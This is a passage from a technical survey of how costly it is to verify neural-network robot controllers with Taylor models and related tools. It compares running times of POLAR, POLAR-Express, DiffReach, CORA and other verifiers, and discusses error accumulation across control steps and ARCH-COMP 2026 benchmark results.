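| 26 | 27 | 378 | 3,654 | 27,405 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |

The lidar policy in He et al. has 26 inputs, so the fourth row applies if all of them are uncertain. Holding its safety budget constant leaves 25 variables and reduces the order-3 count only to 3,276.

Raising the polynomial order from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of terms by 2.5 with two variables, but by more than 70 with 26. An engineer who gets a loose result on a small controller can therefore try a higher order with little extra computation, while doing the same for a lidar policy could increase the run time from seconds to minutes.

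The network's width and depth don't appear in the formula. For a larger network, the program performs more operations on more polynomials, but their maximum length stays the same.

### Multiplications in one layer

In an affine map between two layers of width w, each of the w new polynomials is a weighted sum of the w old ones, so the map takes w² multiplications for each polynomial term. At order 3 with 26 variables, that is about 2.5 million multiplications for a width of 26 and 239 million for a width of 256. When the network runs on a single input, the same map takes 676 multiplications for a width of 26 and 65,536 for a width of 256.

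The program then substitutes each neuron's polynomial into the activation polynomial. The activation polynomial itself is short, because it has one variable and therefore only k + 1 coefficients. The substitution takes more work. At order 3, the program can write the activation polynomial as

c₀ + s·(c₁ + s·(c₂ + c₃·s)),

which requires two multiplications of one long polynomial by another. Each of these involves 26,235 pairs of terms whose combined degree is at most 3, so the kept terms take 52,470 multiplications per neuron.

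The program must also bound the truncated terms. Writing them all out would mean multiplying every pair of terms, about 13 million pairs per product. The program can instead group the terms by degree and multiply the ranges of the groups, which is much faster but misses any cancellation among the truncated terms. POLAR must also do the substitution twice for many neurons, because it compares the Taylor and Bernstein versions after composition.

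Symbolic remainders add matrix products because, at each new layer, the program multiplies the stored matrix of every earlier layer by the new layer's matrix. A network with M hidden layers and an output layer needs M(M + 1)/2 such products, which is 6 for three hidden layers, 15 for five and 55 for ten. Huang and colleagues therefore give the running time as quadratic in depth with symbolic remainders and linear without them.

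| Work at order 3 with 26 variables | Width 26 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One affine map | 2.5 million | 239 million |
| Composing one layer of activations, kept terms only | 1.4 million | 13.4 million |
| One matrix product for symbolic remainders | up to 17,576 | up to 16.8 million |

Making the layers about ten times as wide multiplies the work for the affine map by about 100, for the activations by 10 and for each matrix product by 1,000. For five hidden layers of width 256, the 15 matrix products together take at most 252 million multiplications, about as many as one affine map. With only two input variables, an affine map at that width takes 655,360 multiplications, and a single matrix product can take 26 times as many.

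These counts are large for a small network, but one processor core can do a billion or more multiplications per second. Polynomial software runs well below that rate because it also has to match up terms. Even so, the number of multiplications alone should not make one order-3 pass through a policy of width 26 slow.

### Where sparsity reduces the count

In practice, polynomials often have fewer terms than the formula allows, because an input known exactly adds no variable. In the quadrotor problem that Huang and colleagues used, six of the 12 state variables start at exactly zero, so an order-3 polynomial has at most 84 terms rather than 455.

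The first affine map takes little work because each input is a single variable plus a constant. With 26 variables, it produces linear polynomials of at most 27 terms. Higher-degree terms appear only when the activations square and cube these polynomials. Stable ReLU neurons are linear and create no such terms, so if every neuron is stable, the polynomials stay linear and an affine map at width 256 takes 1.8 million multiplications instead of 239 million.

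Sparse connections limit the number of polynomial terms for a layer or two. Suppose each neuron in the first layer takes input from only five neighbouring lidar beams, so that its order-3 polynomial has 56 terms. If a neuron in the next layer adds up the outputs of neurons from five separate groups of beams, the sum has at most 276 terms, because no term contains beams from more than one group. Applying the activation then multiplies beams from different groups together, which adds most of the terms that the sum lacked.

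A program can also remove a term with a tiny coefficient by adding the term's range to the remainder. This saves work at every later layer but discards the term's dependence on the inputs.

### Running times on different network sizes

Huang and colleagues report that running time scaled well with both depth and width on the quadrotor networks described earlier. The largest network, with five layers of 200 neurons, has 39 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the smallest, with two layers of 64. All the runs used an input radius of 0.05, at which remainders stay small, so the running times reflect direct arithmetic and very little of the extra work that looseness causes.

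A comparison of activation functions shows the direct arithmetic more clearly. In their tests of POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues timed the network calculation separately from the calculation of the system's motion. Two of their benchmarks run for ten control steps and use networks with three hidden layers, but the networks differ in width. The times below are for a single thread.

| Activation | Width 20 | Width 100 | Increase |
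|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.05 s | 1.8 s | 36-fold |
| Sigmoid | 0.7 s | 3.7 s | 5-fold |
| Tanh | 0.7 s | 3.8 s | 5-fold |

Widening the layers fivefold should multiply the work for affine maps by 25 and the work for activations by 5. Running times for sigmoid and tanh networks grew about as fast as the activation work, which suggests that composition took most of the time in the narrow networks. ReLU networks need little or no composition when most neurons are stable, and their times grew more like the affine work. At width 100, the difference in running time between activation types shrinks to a factor of two, as we would expect once affine maps take most of the time. This agreement is only rough evidence, because the two benchmarks use different systems, with four and three state variables, and separately tuned settings.

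Raising the polynomial order increased running time less than the formula predicts. For six variables, going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies the number of possible terms by 7.5, but on the quadrotor at radius 0.05 it raised POLAR's running time by only 17%, from 231 to 270 seconds. POLAR either stored far fewer terms than the maximum or spent most of its time on work that does not depend on the number of terms.

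### When looseness adds to the running time

People often say that large networks are hard to verify because accumulating error slows verification down. POLAR's ablation on the quadrotor tests this fairly cleanly, because the network stays the same while the size of the error changes. The table gives the running times in seconds, with a dash where the analysis failed.

| Input radius | Order 3, Taylor only | Order 3, full method | Order 4, Taylor only | Order 4, full method |
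|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 273 | 251 | 332 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 352 | 287 | 431 | 304 |
| 0.2 | 721 | 394 | 761 | 396 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 1,271 |

On the same network and starting set, at radius 0.2 and order 3, the full method took 45% less time than Taylor models alone, although it does more arithmetic per layer. Its remainder was less than a fifth as wide, so the saving must come from avoiding the extra work that wider sets cause. But at radius 0.05 and order 2, where there was little error to remove, adding symbolic remainders increased the time from 229 to 233 seconds.

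In the last column, the time rises almost fivefold from the smallest radius to the largest, although the number of possible terms is the same in every row. According to Huang and colleagues, larger starting sets take longer because the enclosure of the system's motion has to keep more terms. Looseness can also make a higher order necessary. At radius 0.4, only order 4 succeeded, and with 26 variables it allows 7.5 times as many terms as order 3.

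These times cover 50 control steps, and a wide set from one step slows down the next. The slowdown can be much larger when the verifier passes on only ranges. Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, a program that encloses the motion of a system described by differential equations. On a system with two state variables and a ReLU network with two layers of 20 neurons, the combination ran for 230 seconds without determining whether the property held, while single-threaded POLAR-Express proved it in 0.17 seconds. Wang and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN is quite fast, but the large enclosures slow the later steps.

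A single pass through a network behaves differently. In their tests on randomly initialised tanh networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab timed other methods alongside their own:

| Hidden layers | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Hessian bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 0.05 s |
| 2 | 0.002 s | 0.05 s | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 0.003 s | 0.13 s | 47.5 s |

The Taylor-model time grew 6.5-fold from one layer to three. A Taylor model makes one pass and returns whatever enclosure results, so accumulated error widens the enclosure but barely affects the time. The Hessian method splits the input until it meets a fixed tolerance, so accumulated error makes it slower instead. A fair comparison therefore needs both time and enclosure width, because times alone would make Taylor models look far better with depth than they are.

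In the same paper's quadrotor experiment, replacing the simplest derivative bound with the semidefinite one reduced the number of pieces from 1.67 million to 0.46 million and the time from 711 to 181 seconds. The time per piece stayed at about 0.4 milliseconds, so nearly all of the saving came from having fewer pieces.

A tighter bound doesn't always save time. On a much smaller problem with two state variables, the paper's own improved bound needed about 670 pieces and 0.53 seconds. The semidefinite bound lowered the number of pieces only to 630 and took 0.8 seconds to compute, so the total time rose to 1.36 seconds.

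Accumulated error therefore increases running time only when the verifier tries to reduce it or must continue from a set that is already too wide. The direct arithmetic grows even without error, but for a fixed number of inputs it grows only polynomially with width and depth, while splitting can make the growth exponential.

### What else differs between the published timings

Wang and colleagues say scalability depends mainly on the number of state variables, the length of a control step and the number of steps. Two of their problems seem to support this. Both use sigmoid networks with three layers of 64 neurons and three outputs. The network calculation took 10.1 seconds over 30 steps for the rotation of a rigid body, which has six state variables. It took 809 seconds over 50 steps for the quadrotor, which has 12, or about 48 times as long per step.

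However, the number of state variables can't fully explain the difference. Both problems start with only six uncertain variables, so the polynomials in the initial-state variables have the same maximum number of terms at any given order. The quadrotor's starting ranges are 0.8 wide, and the rigid body's are 0.01 wide. The ablation suggests that the wider ranges account for part of the difference, although the two systems also move differently.

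Settings also have a large effect on runtime. Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is the same as POLAR for networks without ReLU. Yet the rigid-body problem took 194 seconds in the POLAR paper and 10.6 seconds in the POLAR-Express paper, on a machine with the same description. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for each benchmark, which probably explains most of the 18-fold difference. A two- or threefold difference in runtime between tools in such benchmark tables is therefore weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

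### Parallel threads in POLAR-Express

Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's results, so a program can compute their Taylor models in parallel. POLAR-Express divides the neurons among several threads for both the affine map and the activations. It must still compute the layers in order, so multithreading helps more with wide networks than with deep ones.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with 12 threads on a processor with six cores:

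| Problem | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | System's motion, 12 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU controller, 2 layers of 20 | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |
| ReLU controller, 3 layers of 100 | 1.8 s | 2.4 s | 0.02 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 2 layers of 64 | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Quadrotor, 3 layers of 64 | 809 s | 317 s | 213 s |

Using multiple threads made the network calculation 2.6 times faster on the quadrotor. The total time fell only from 1,007 to 529 seconds, because the threads don't speed up the calculation of the motion. Even with infinitely many threads, the total would still be about 200 seconds. On the small controller, the network calculation became six times slower, because starting and coordinating the threads took longer than the work they shared.

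Multithreading speeds up the computation by at most a factor equal to the number of cores. That can offset doubling a network's width, but not raising the polynomial order from 2 to 4 with 26 variables.

### Fixed-size polynomials on a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of calculations at once, provided that they all have the same form. Ordinary Taylor models fit this poorly, because the list of terms varies from one polynomial to the next and changes during the calculation. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, avoid the problem by fixing the form of the polynomial in advance. Their program, DiffReach, represents a set of states as

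c + A·z + I or c + A·z + B·τ·z + I.

Here z lists the state variables and time, τ is time, and I is the remainder. The matrices A and B have n rows and n + 1 columns for n state variables, so their size grows as n². The second form keeps products of time and a state variable but drops products of two state variables.

For 72 state variables, the second form stores about 10,700 numbers. Dense polynomials in the same variables would need about 200,000 coefficients at order 2 and 5.1 million at order 3.

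Shen and Chou use CROWN's backward linear bounds for the network and keep these Taylor models for the physics. They judge that passing Taylor models through the network layer by layer makes linear ones too loose, while higher-order ones take too much computation and are hard to express as matrix operations. CROWN's computation grows with the cube of the width, but it doesn't involve long lists of polynomial terms.

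The two parts fit together because a linear Taylor model is a pair of parallel linear bounds. CROWN normally returns an upper and a lower bound with different slopes, so DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal. To pass in a set of states c + A·z + I, it treats the remainder I as extra inputs r, each within its interval, and applies CROWN to the network f(c + A·z + r). DiffReach turns the effect of r into an interval only at the output, so errors in r can still cancel inside the network, as they can with symbolic remainders.

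Shen and Chou contrast this with earlier tools, including POLAR, which they say typically pass only intervals between the network and the physics. That is inaccurate for POLAR, which passes a Taylor model into the network and gets another one back. DiffReach differs from POLAR in that it uses shorter polynomials and backward bounds and runs on a GPU.

### What the shorter polynomials give up

A linear form puts all of a function's curvature into the remainder, but on a narrow range the remainder may grow only slightly. The order-3 Taylor model of the earlier network tanh(2·tanh(x)) had a remainder of ±0.0059 for x between −0.2 and 0.2. The line 1.907x with a remainder of ±0.0061 also encloses the network on that range. A well-chosen line does nearly as well here because the cubic model's Lagrange bound was loose. A program has to find such a line without access to the true curve, so its remainder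 may be larger.

Equal slopes also reduce precision. For an unstable ReLU on [−1, 1], the tightest pair of parallel lines forms a band 0.5 tall across the whole range. The triangle from ordinary linear bounds is 0.5 tall only at zero and narrows to nothing at both ends. DiffReach also converts the products with time into an interval before it passes a set of the second form to CROWN. Shen and Chou expect the resulting loss of precision to be modest because the time steps are short.

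Handling one time step at a time also reduces computation. In one test, DiffReach and a CROWN baseline computed reachable sets over ten steps from 128 starting sets, using a randomly initialised network of three 96-neuron layers that predicts a system's next state. DiffReach's sets were slightly looser, but it ran about 100 times faster than the baseline, which propagates bounds across all the steps together. By the earlier count, treating ten steps as one network ten times as deep takes about ten times the work of ten separate passes. The rest of the speedup probably comes from the implementation.

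They also compared DiffReach with immrax, an interval-based GPU tool, on a quadrotor described by equations, without a neural network. Immrax was slightly faster but gave much looser sets, which grew to infinite size in up to 95% of cases. Neither comparison shows how much precision DiffReach loses by using shorter polynomials. Measuring that directly would require a comparison with POLAR-Express or another high-order Taylor-model tool.

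### Splitting and the 72-dimensional test

A GPU makes splitting much faster because it can process many pieces together. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, dividing the input into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6, while the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. DiffReach is also differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in its inputs or parameters affects the size of the set. Twenty rounds of refinement using this information, without splitting, reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

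The largest test, with 72 state variables, simulates six quadrotors that fly in different directions while spring-like forces pull them towards the centre of the group. The starting positions and velocities can be off by up to 0.05, and the simulation runs for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor with 12 state variables. The larger test stores about 34 times as many coefficients, so the GPU must have had much unused capacity in the smaller one.

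In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs, so on average they were at most 37% wider than necessary. This is a good result for so many variables, but Shen and Chou do not mention a neural network in the test. The test shows that the motion calculation scales well with the number of state variables, but it does not show how the method would perform with a larger policy network.

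A robot arm with ten joints was harder, although it had only 40 state variables. Each joint velocity could be wrong by up to 0.1 radians per second, and the test ran for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The table gives the computed range of the arm's tip in two directions.

| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
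| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Processing 512 pieces took about seven times as long as processing one, and the range in x was still about 50% wider than the simulated range. Halving the range of each of the ten joint velocities just once would take 1,024 pieces, so the computation needed for splitting still grows exponentially, even on parallel hardware.

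### Training with the verifier in the loop

Because DiffReach is fast and differentiable, Shen and Chou can run it during training. They add a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual training error:

total loss = prediction or tracking error + λ·log(1 + V).

V is the sum of the reachable set's widths over all state variables and time steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm keeps the very large sets that appear early in training from dominating the updates. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually extends them, while the assumed input error shrinks from a larger value to its target.

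Researchers trained models and controllers for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, and tested them on 1,000 random starting sets. Networks trained with the penalty had much tighter reachable sets and only slightly worse ordinary performance. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 neurons or three of 96, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty still works on much larger ones.

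They then used the trained models in a planner that repeatedly chooses a short sequence of actions and penalises those with large or unsafe reachable sets. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with ordinary models. On a real robot arm, it ran at about 10 plans per second, or 5 with gradient-based refinement. The hardware trial was only a demonstration. The guarantees apply to the learned model, so the block can leave the computed set if it moves differently from the model's prediction.

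The reachable sets were looser over longer time horizons. For the learned quadrotor model, their median volume was 1.32 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 1.89 times at five times that horizon. With a neural controller acting on the full equations of motion, the ratio rose from 1.86 to 18.6. A volume ratio can exaggerate the looseness when there are many variables. If the volume covers all 12 state variables, a ratio of 18.6 corresponds to about 28% extra width in each.

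The medians also leave out every run in which the reachable set became infinite, as it did in 42% of the controller runs. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw ranges into a total of eight pieces reduced that share to 24% and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2.

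## Error that returns through the robot's motion

In a closed loop, any looseness in the verifier's enclosure of one action also enlarges the network's next input set.

### The closed-loop algorithm

Most tools assume that the robot reads its state at fixed intervals, computes an action instantly and holds it until the next reading. One such interval is a control step. During the step, the robot moves according to a differential equation, which gives the state's rate of change for any state and action. Starting from a set X₀ of possible states, the verifier repeats the following for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

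1. Compute an enclosure Uⱼ of every action the network can give for a state in Xⱼ.
2. Divide the control step into short time segments and compute a flowpipe for each, which encloses every state the robot can pass through during that segment.
3. Compare the flowpipes with the obstacles or other unsafe states.
4. Take the enclosure at the end of the last segment as Xⱼ₊₁.

The flowpipes have to cover the time between readings because the robot can hit something during that time. At 1 metre per second with a control step of 0.2 seconds, it travels 20 centimetres before the network acts again.

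Step 2 also adds error, because most nonlinear differential equations have no formula for their solutions. Each pass through the loop therefore adds error from both the network and the motion to the error carried forward from all earlier passes.

### Why the calculation covers a fixed time

The algorithm stops after a chosen number of control steps. Without such a limit, no program could answer every reachability question about closed loops, even with unlimited computing time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* using a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop the machine. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it ever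 stops.

The proof turns the machine into a ReLU network with six hidden layers. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs, and outputs their values after one instruction. The "robot" stores the outputs and returns them as the next inputs. A program that could always determine whether this loop reaches the "stop" line would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, so no such program exists. The example has a single starting state and trivial physics, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of steps.

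With a limit of 50 steps, a program can easily check this example by running the loop 50 times. If the robot can start anywhere in a region and its motion is piecewise linear, the reachable set at each step is a finite union of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides). A program can compute and check all 50 sets, although the number of polyhedra may grow exponentially. Without a step limit, the same program would eventually find any violation, but it might run forever on a safe system.

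*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that for general nonlinear motion, the exact problem remains undecidable even over a bounded period, which is why tools compute over-approximations. Flowpipes that miss every obstacle prove that the robot is safe until the time limit. A tool can also prove that the robot reaches its goal by showing that the whole enclosure lies inside the goal region at some moment. Neither proof covers what happens after the limit, which is often 5 or 10 seconds in the problems below.

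### How a good bound on one action fails over fifty steps

Suppose again that a robot drifts sideways from a line. Its drift x starts within ±0.2 metres, and the network always corrects exactly half of it, so the drift halves at every step. The verifier bounds the correction to x/2 ± 0.01 metres. This is a good bound for a single decision, because it gives a range of ±0.11 metres when the true range is ±0.1 metres.

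If the verifier passes the formula x/2 ± 0.01 to the motion calculation, the new drift is x/2 ± 0.01. If it passes only the formula's range, the motion calculation must include the case where the largest drift is combined with a correction in the wrong direction. The calculated maximum drift then grows by half plus 0.01 at every step.

| Control steps | True largest drift | Formula passed on | Range passed on |
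|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.11 m | 0.31 m |
| 4 | 0.0125 m | 0.031 m | 1.09 m |
| 10 | 0.0002 m | 0.020 m | 12.7 m |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.020 m | 140,000 km |

Both columns use the same bound on the network. The formula works partly because this controller is stable. At each step, the controller halves earlier errors along with the drift, so the errors never add up to more than 0.02. If the closed loop instead amplified errors by 10% per step, the same ±0.01 would accumulate to ±11.6 after 50 steps, even with the formula.

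In practice, the error added at each step also grows, because the feedback between layers continues from one control step to the next. Over 50 control steps, the error from a policy with three hidden layers passes through 150 hidden layers and 50 motion calculations.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* gives a measured example with only two state variables, both starting between 0.7 and 0.9. The first changes at the rate x₂ − x₁³, and the second at a rate equal to the action. POLAR's enclosures stayed fairly close to the simulated states for two steps and then widened rapidly. From the third step to the fourth, the remainder of the network's Taylor model grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the remainder for the motion grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. The motion remainder is smaller partly because the action affects the state only over a short control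 step.

This example motivates a rival method, so it may show POLAR at its worst. POLAR's developers tested it on a benchmark with the same starting box and a similar target, and it proved the property for all four networks they tried. Even with two state variables, the network's weights and the tool's settings can evidently determine whether the enclosure is tight or useless.

### Passing on ranges or formulas

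Wang and colleagues also classify whole tools by whether they use range or function enclosures. Range-based tools usually connect an existing network verifier to an existing motion tool. They are easier to build than function-based tools and often work well on simple problems. The function-based tools, POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0, express the current state in terms of the initial state and have to handle long polynomials.

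They tested both groups on six small problems with two to four state variables, using four networks for each problem. The table shows how many of these 24 cases each tool proved or disproved.

| Tool | Group | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | formula | 24 of 24 |
| Verisig 2.0 | formula | 11 of 12 (it does not handle ReLU) |
| CORA | range | 22 of 24 |
| JuliaReach | range | 16 of 24 |
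| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | range | 2 of 24 |
| NNV | range | 0 of 24 |

Results within the range group varied from very good to very bad, so the two labels are too coarse to predict how a tool will perform. CORA, which gave 22 answers, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets and keep links between state variables, although they are not formulas in the initial state. Three of its answers are less certain because they are for a problem on which CORA's simulations differed from those of the other tools. α,β-CROWN with Flow\* passed plain intervals between the two tools and settled almost nothing, although α,β-CROWN is among the best verifiers for a single decision.

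Comparison with a newer tool shows the effect of those intervals more directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach, which also combines CROWN-style bounds with Flow\* but passes the linear bounds on as formulas instead of intervals. Both combinations were tested on what appears to be the same problem, using a swinging weight to steady a cart on a spring, with a sigmoid network of three 20-neuron layers. The starting ranges, target and number of steps are identical. The version with intervals was inconclusive after 217.5 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the property in 7.1. The computers differed and CROWN-Reach has other improvements, but faster hardware alone would not have turned an inconclusive enclosure into a proof.

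### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Two existing tools are hard to connect when they represent sets differently. The JuliaReach toolbox uses Taylor models for the motion and zonotopes for the network. The easy conversion puts a box around the set at every step, which discards all links between variables. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) presents a conversion that loses less information.

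The method uses a structured zonotope, in which each of n coordinates is a centre plus multiples of n shared unknowns, plus one unknown of its own. This has the same form as a linear Taylor model, with the shared unknowns as the polynomial's variables and each coordinate's own unknown as its remainder, so converting this zonotope to a Taylor model is exact.

In the other direction, the linear terms carry over exactly and everything else goes into a box. Their example is a Taylor model with no remainder, where z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1:

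- p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₁²
- p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3z₁ + 0.8z₂ + 0.6z₂²

Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The structured zonotope is therefore

- p₁: 2.0 − 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ ± 0.3
- p₂: 1.5 + 0.3z₁ + 0.8z₂ ± 0.3.

For example, suppose the next calculation uses 2p₁ − p₂, whose true range is about [1.25, 4.7]. The zonotope gives [0.3, 4.7] because z₂ cancels. A box around the set gives [−1.3, 6.3], more than twice as wide as the true range, because nothing cancels.

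The algorithm also keeps the robot's state as a Taylor model throughout. It sends a zonotope copy of the state through the network, converts the resulting actions into a Taylor model, and attaches them to the original Taylor model of the state. This preserves the polynomial links between state variables from one control step to the next.

In the paper's formulas, the Taylor model of the actions has its own variables, so the motion calculation seems to lose the link between each state and its action. In the drift example, the correction would no longer cancel part of the drift. This is probably why Wang and colleagues put JuliaReach in the range group, even though Schilling and colleagues report that it preserves most dependencies between control steps. The algorithm also loses some precision because it must merge the many unknowns that the network's neurons add before it can form a structured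 zonotope.

The main test used a simple vehicle model with four state variables and a network of 500 neurons in one layer. The vehicle enters its target region only at the end of 50 control steps, so the proof needs a tight enclosure. JuliaReach failed at first because one lower limit fell slightly outside the target, but it completed the proof in 93 seconds after splitting the starting set into 24 boxes. Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to the whole network, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds because it must repeat its analysis for each of the two outputs.

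The ranking reversed on the cart problem with a ReLU network. Sherlock took 30 seconds, while JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds because it needed so much splitting. On a double pendulum, however, Sherlock's enclosure diverged after seven control steps, even when Schilling and colleagues cut each starting range into 30,000 pieces.

### The quadrotor comparison

The tools differed most in POLAR's quadrotor test with starting ranges of ±0.4. Huang and colleagues report that POLAR completed all 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. NNV ran out of memory during the first step.

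POLAR and Verisig 2.0 both use Taylor models, so the difference between them can't come from one using ranges and the other formulas. When the remainder is as large as 10¹⁵, the link to the initial state no longer helps.

Huang and colleagues developed POLAR and ran the competing tools themselves, so the choice of settings may have favoured their own program. Many of the same people repeated the test for POLAR-Express with more tools, choosing the best settings they could find for each:

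| Tool | Control steps completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express, 12 threads | 50 | 529 s |
| JuliaReach | 25 | 61 s |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | 3 | 370 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | 1 | 17,940 s |
| NNV | 1 | 326 s |

CORA is missing from the table because its computed sets did not contain all the simulated flights, so they were not valid enclosures.

In the 2026 competition, where the tools' own developers took part, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the property for a quadrotor problem with the same starting ranges, network size and number of steps. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges shrank from ±0.4 to ±0.004. POLAR is therefore no longer the only tool to succeed on this quadrotor, although an independent check of CORA's proof would be worthwhile given the earlier fault.

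### ARCH-COMP 2026

That competition, ARCH-COMP, has had a category for neural network controllers for eight years. The 2026 round had 12 benchmarks and ran four tools on the same server: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 did not take part. The immrax results are not directly comparable with the others, because immrax assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of once per control step.

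The problems are small, as no network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the systems have between two and 12 state variables. Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can handle larger networks when analysing a network on its own. The controllers take as input the state, or simple quantities computed from it, whereas the policy in He et al. mostly takes lidar distances.

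The table shows some of the results, with the number of pieces in brackets where a tool split the starting set evenly.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (unicycle) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s (21) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 2 × 25 | 20 | unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
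| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s (640) | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s (25) | 8 s |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard verification will be. The vehicle's network has ten times as many neurons as the double pendulum's and runs for more steps, yet all three tools verified it within 11 seconds. The pendulum starts from much wider ranges, and its motion is strongly nonlinear.

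No tool solved the docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, but loose enclosures also seem to contribute. CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably over the 40 steps although the simulated flights looked stable, and JuliaReach could prove safety when the range of starting velocities was halved. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three tools verified a docking problem over 120 steps, but from a far smaller starting region.

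The task of balancing a pole on a moving cart also remains unsolved from its full starting set. CORA succeeded only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 control steps over 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high control frequency makes the enclosures looser, as we would expect if every step adds error.

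The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. The choice of controller made a larger difference to verification time. In the navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Two networks of the same size were trained for this task, one on single states and the other on whole sets of states at once. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster.

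## Network designs and training that keep verification feasible

Manganaris and colleagues argue that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also limits how confident anyone can be in them. Size seems to be only part of that complexity, since the two ARCH-COMP navigation networks are the same size but differed greatly in verification time. An engineer who wants a verifiable policy can also change its inputs, weights, activation functions or training, each of which affects a different part of the computation.

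### Fewer inputs, narrower layers, fewer layers

Reducing the number of uncertain inputs saves the most work for Taylor models and input splitting. For example, a designer could group a policy's 24 lidar distances into eight sectors and pass on only the shortest distance in each. An order-3 polynomial then has at most 165 terms instead of 2,925, and halving every input range once gives 256 boxes instead of 16.8 million. The proof still covers the original sensor errors, because if each of a sector's three readings is wrong by at most 0.01, the shortest is too. However, the policy's inputs no longer show where in a sector an obstacle lies, so it may treat a doorway narrower than a sector as closed.

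*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) describes a verifier that estimates whether splitting an input or splitting neurons will tighten its bounds more. For a controller with 17 inputs, 99.6% of the splits it made were on inputs. With hundreds of inputs, each input contributes so little to a neuron's range that halving the input's range barely tightens the bounds, and splitting neurons tends to work better.

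Narrowing the layers reduces the number of multiplications, the number of neurons that can be unstable and, for weights of a given size, the sum that multiplies incoming errors. Removing a layer eliminates one factor from the remainder recursion. BernBRS provides a test that varies width and depth separately, but it solves the reverse of the usual problem, starting from a set of acceptable outputs and looking for the inputs that produce them. The program returns an inner set, in which every input is certain to give an acceptable output. Coverage is the fraction of the true input set that this inner set contains.

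With 100 neurons per layer, going from two to four hidden layers roughly doubled the running time and reduced the coverage from 0.85 to 0.74 on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and from 0.73 to 0.61 on traffic signs (GTSRB). In a separate test with four hidden layers and larger input boxes, going from 100 to 500 neurons per layer reduced the coverage from 0.63 to 0.48 on digits and from 0.43 to 0.37 on signs. The running time rose from 16 seconds to 73 on digits and 137 on signs. Each figure is an average over only three images. These networks also all had the same kind of training, which limits how unevenly a layer can stretch its inputs.

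The 28 controllers in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* show a similar pattern for robot-like tasks. They come in pairs, a smaller and a larger network for the same task and activation function. POLAR failed on four controllers, each the larger of its pair. The larger networks usually had both more layers and more neurons per layer, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

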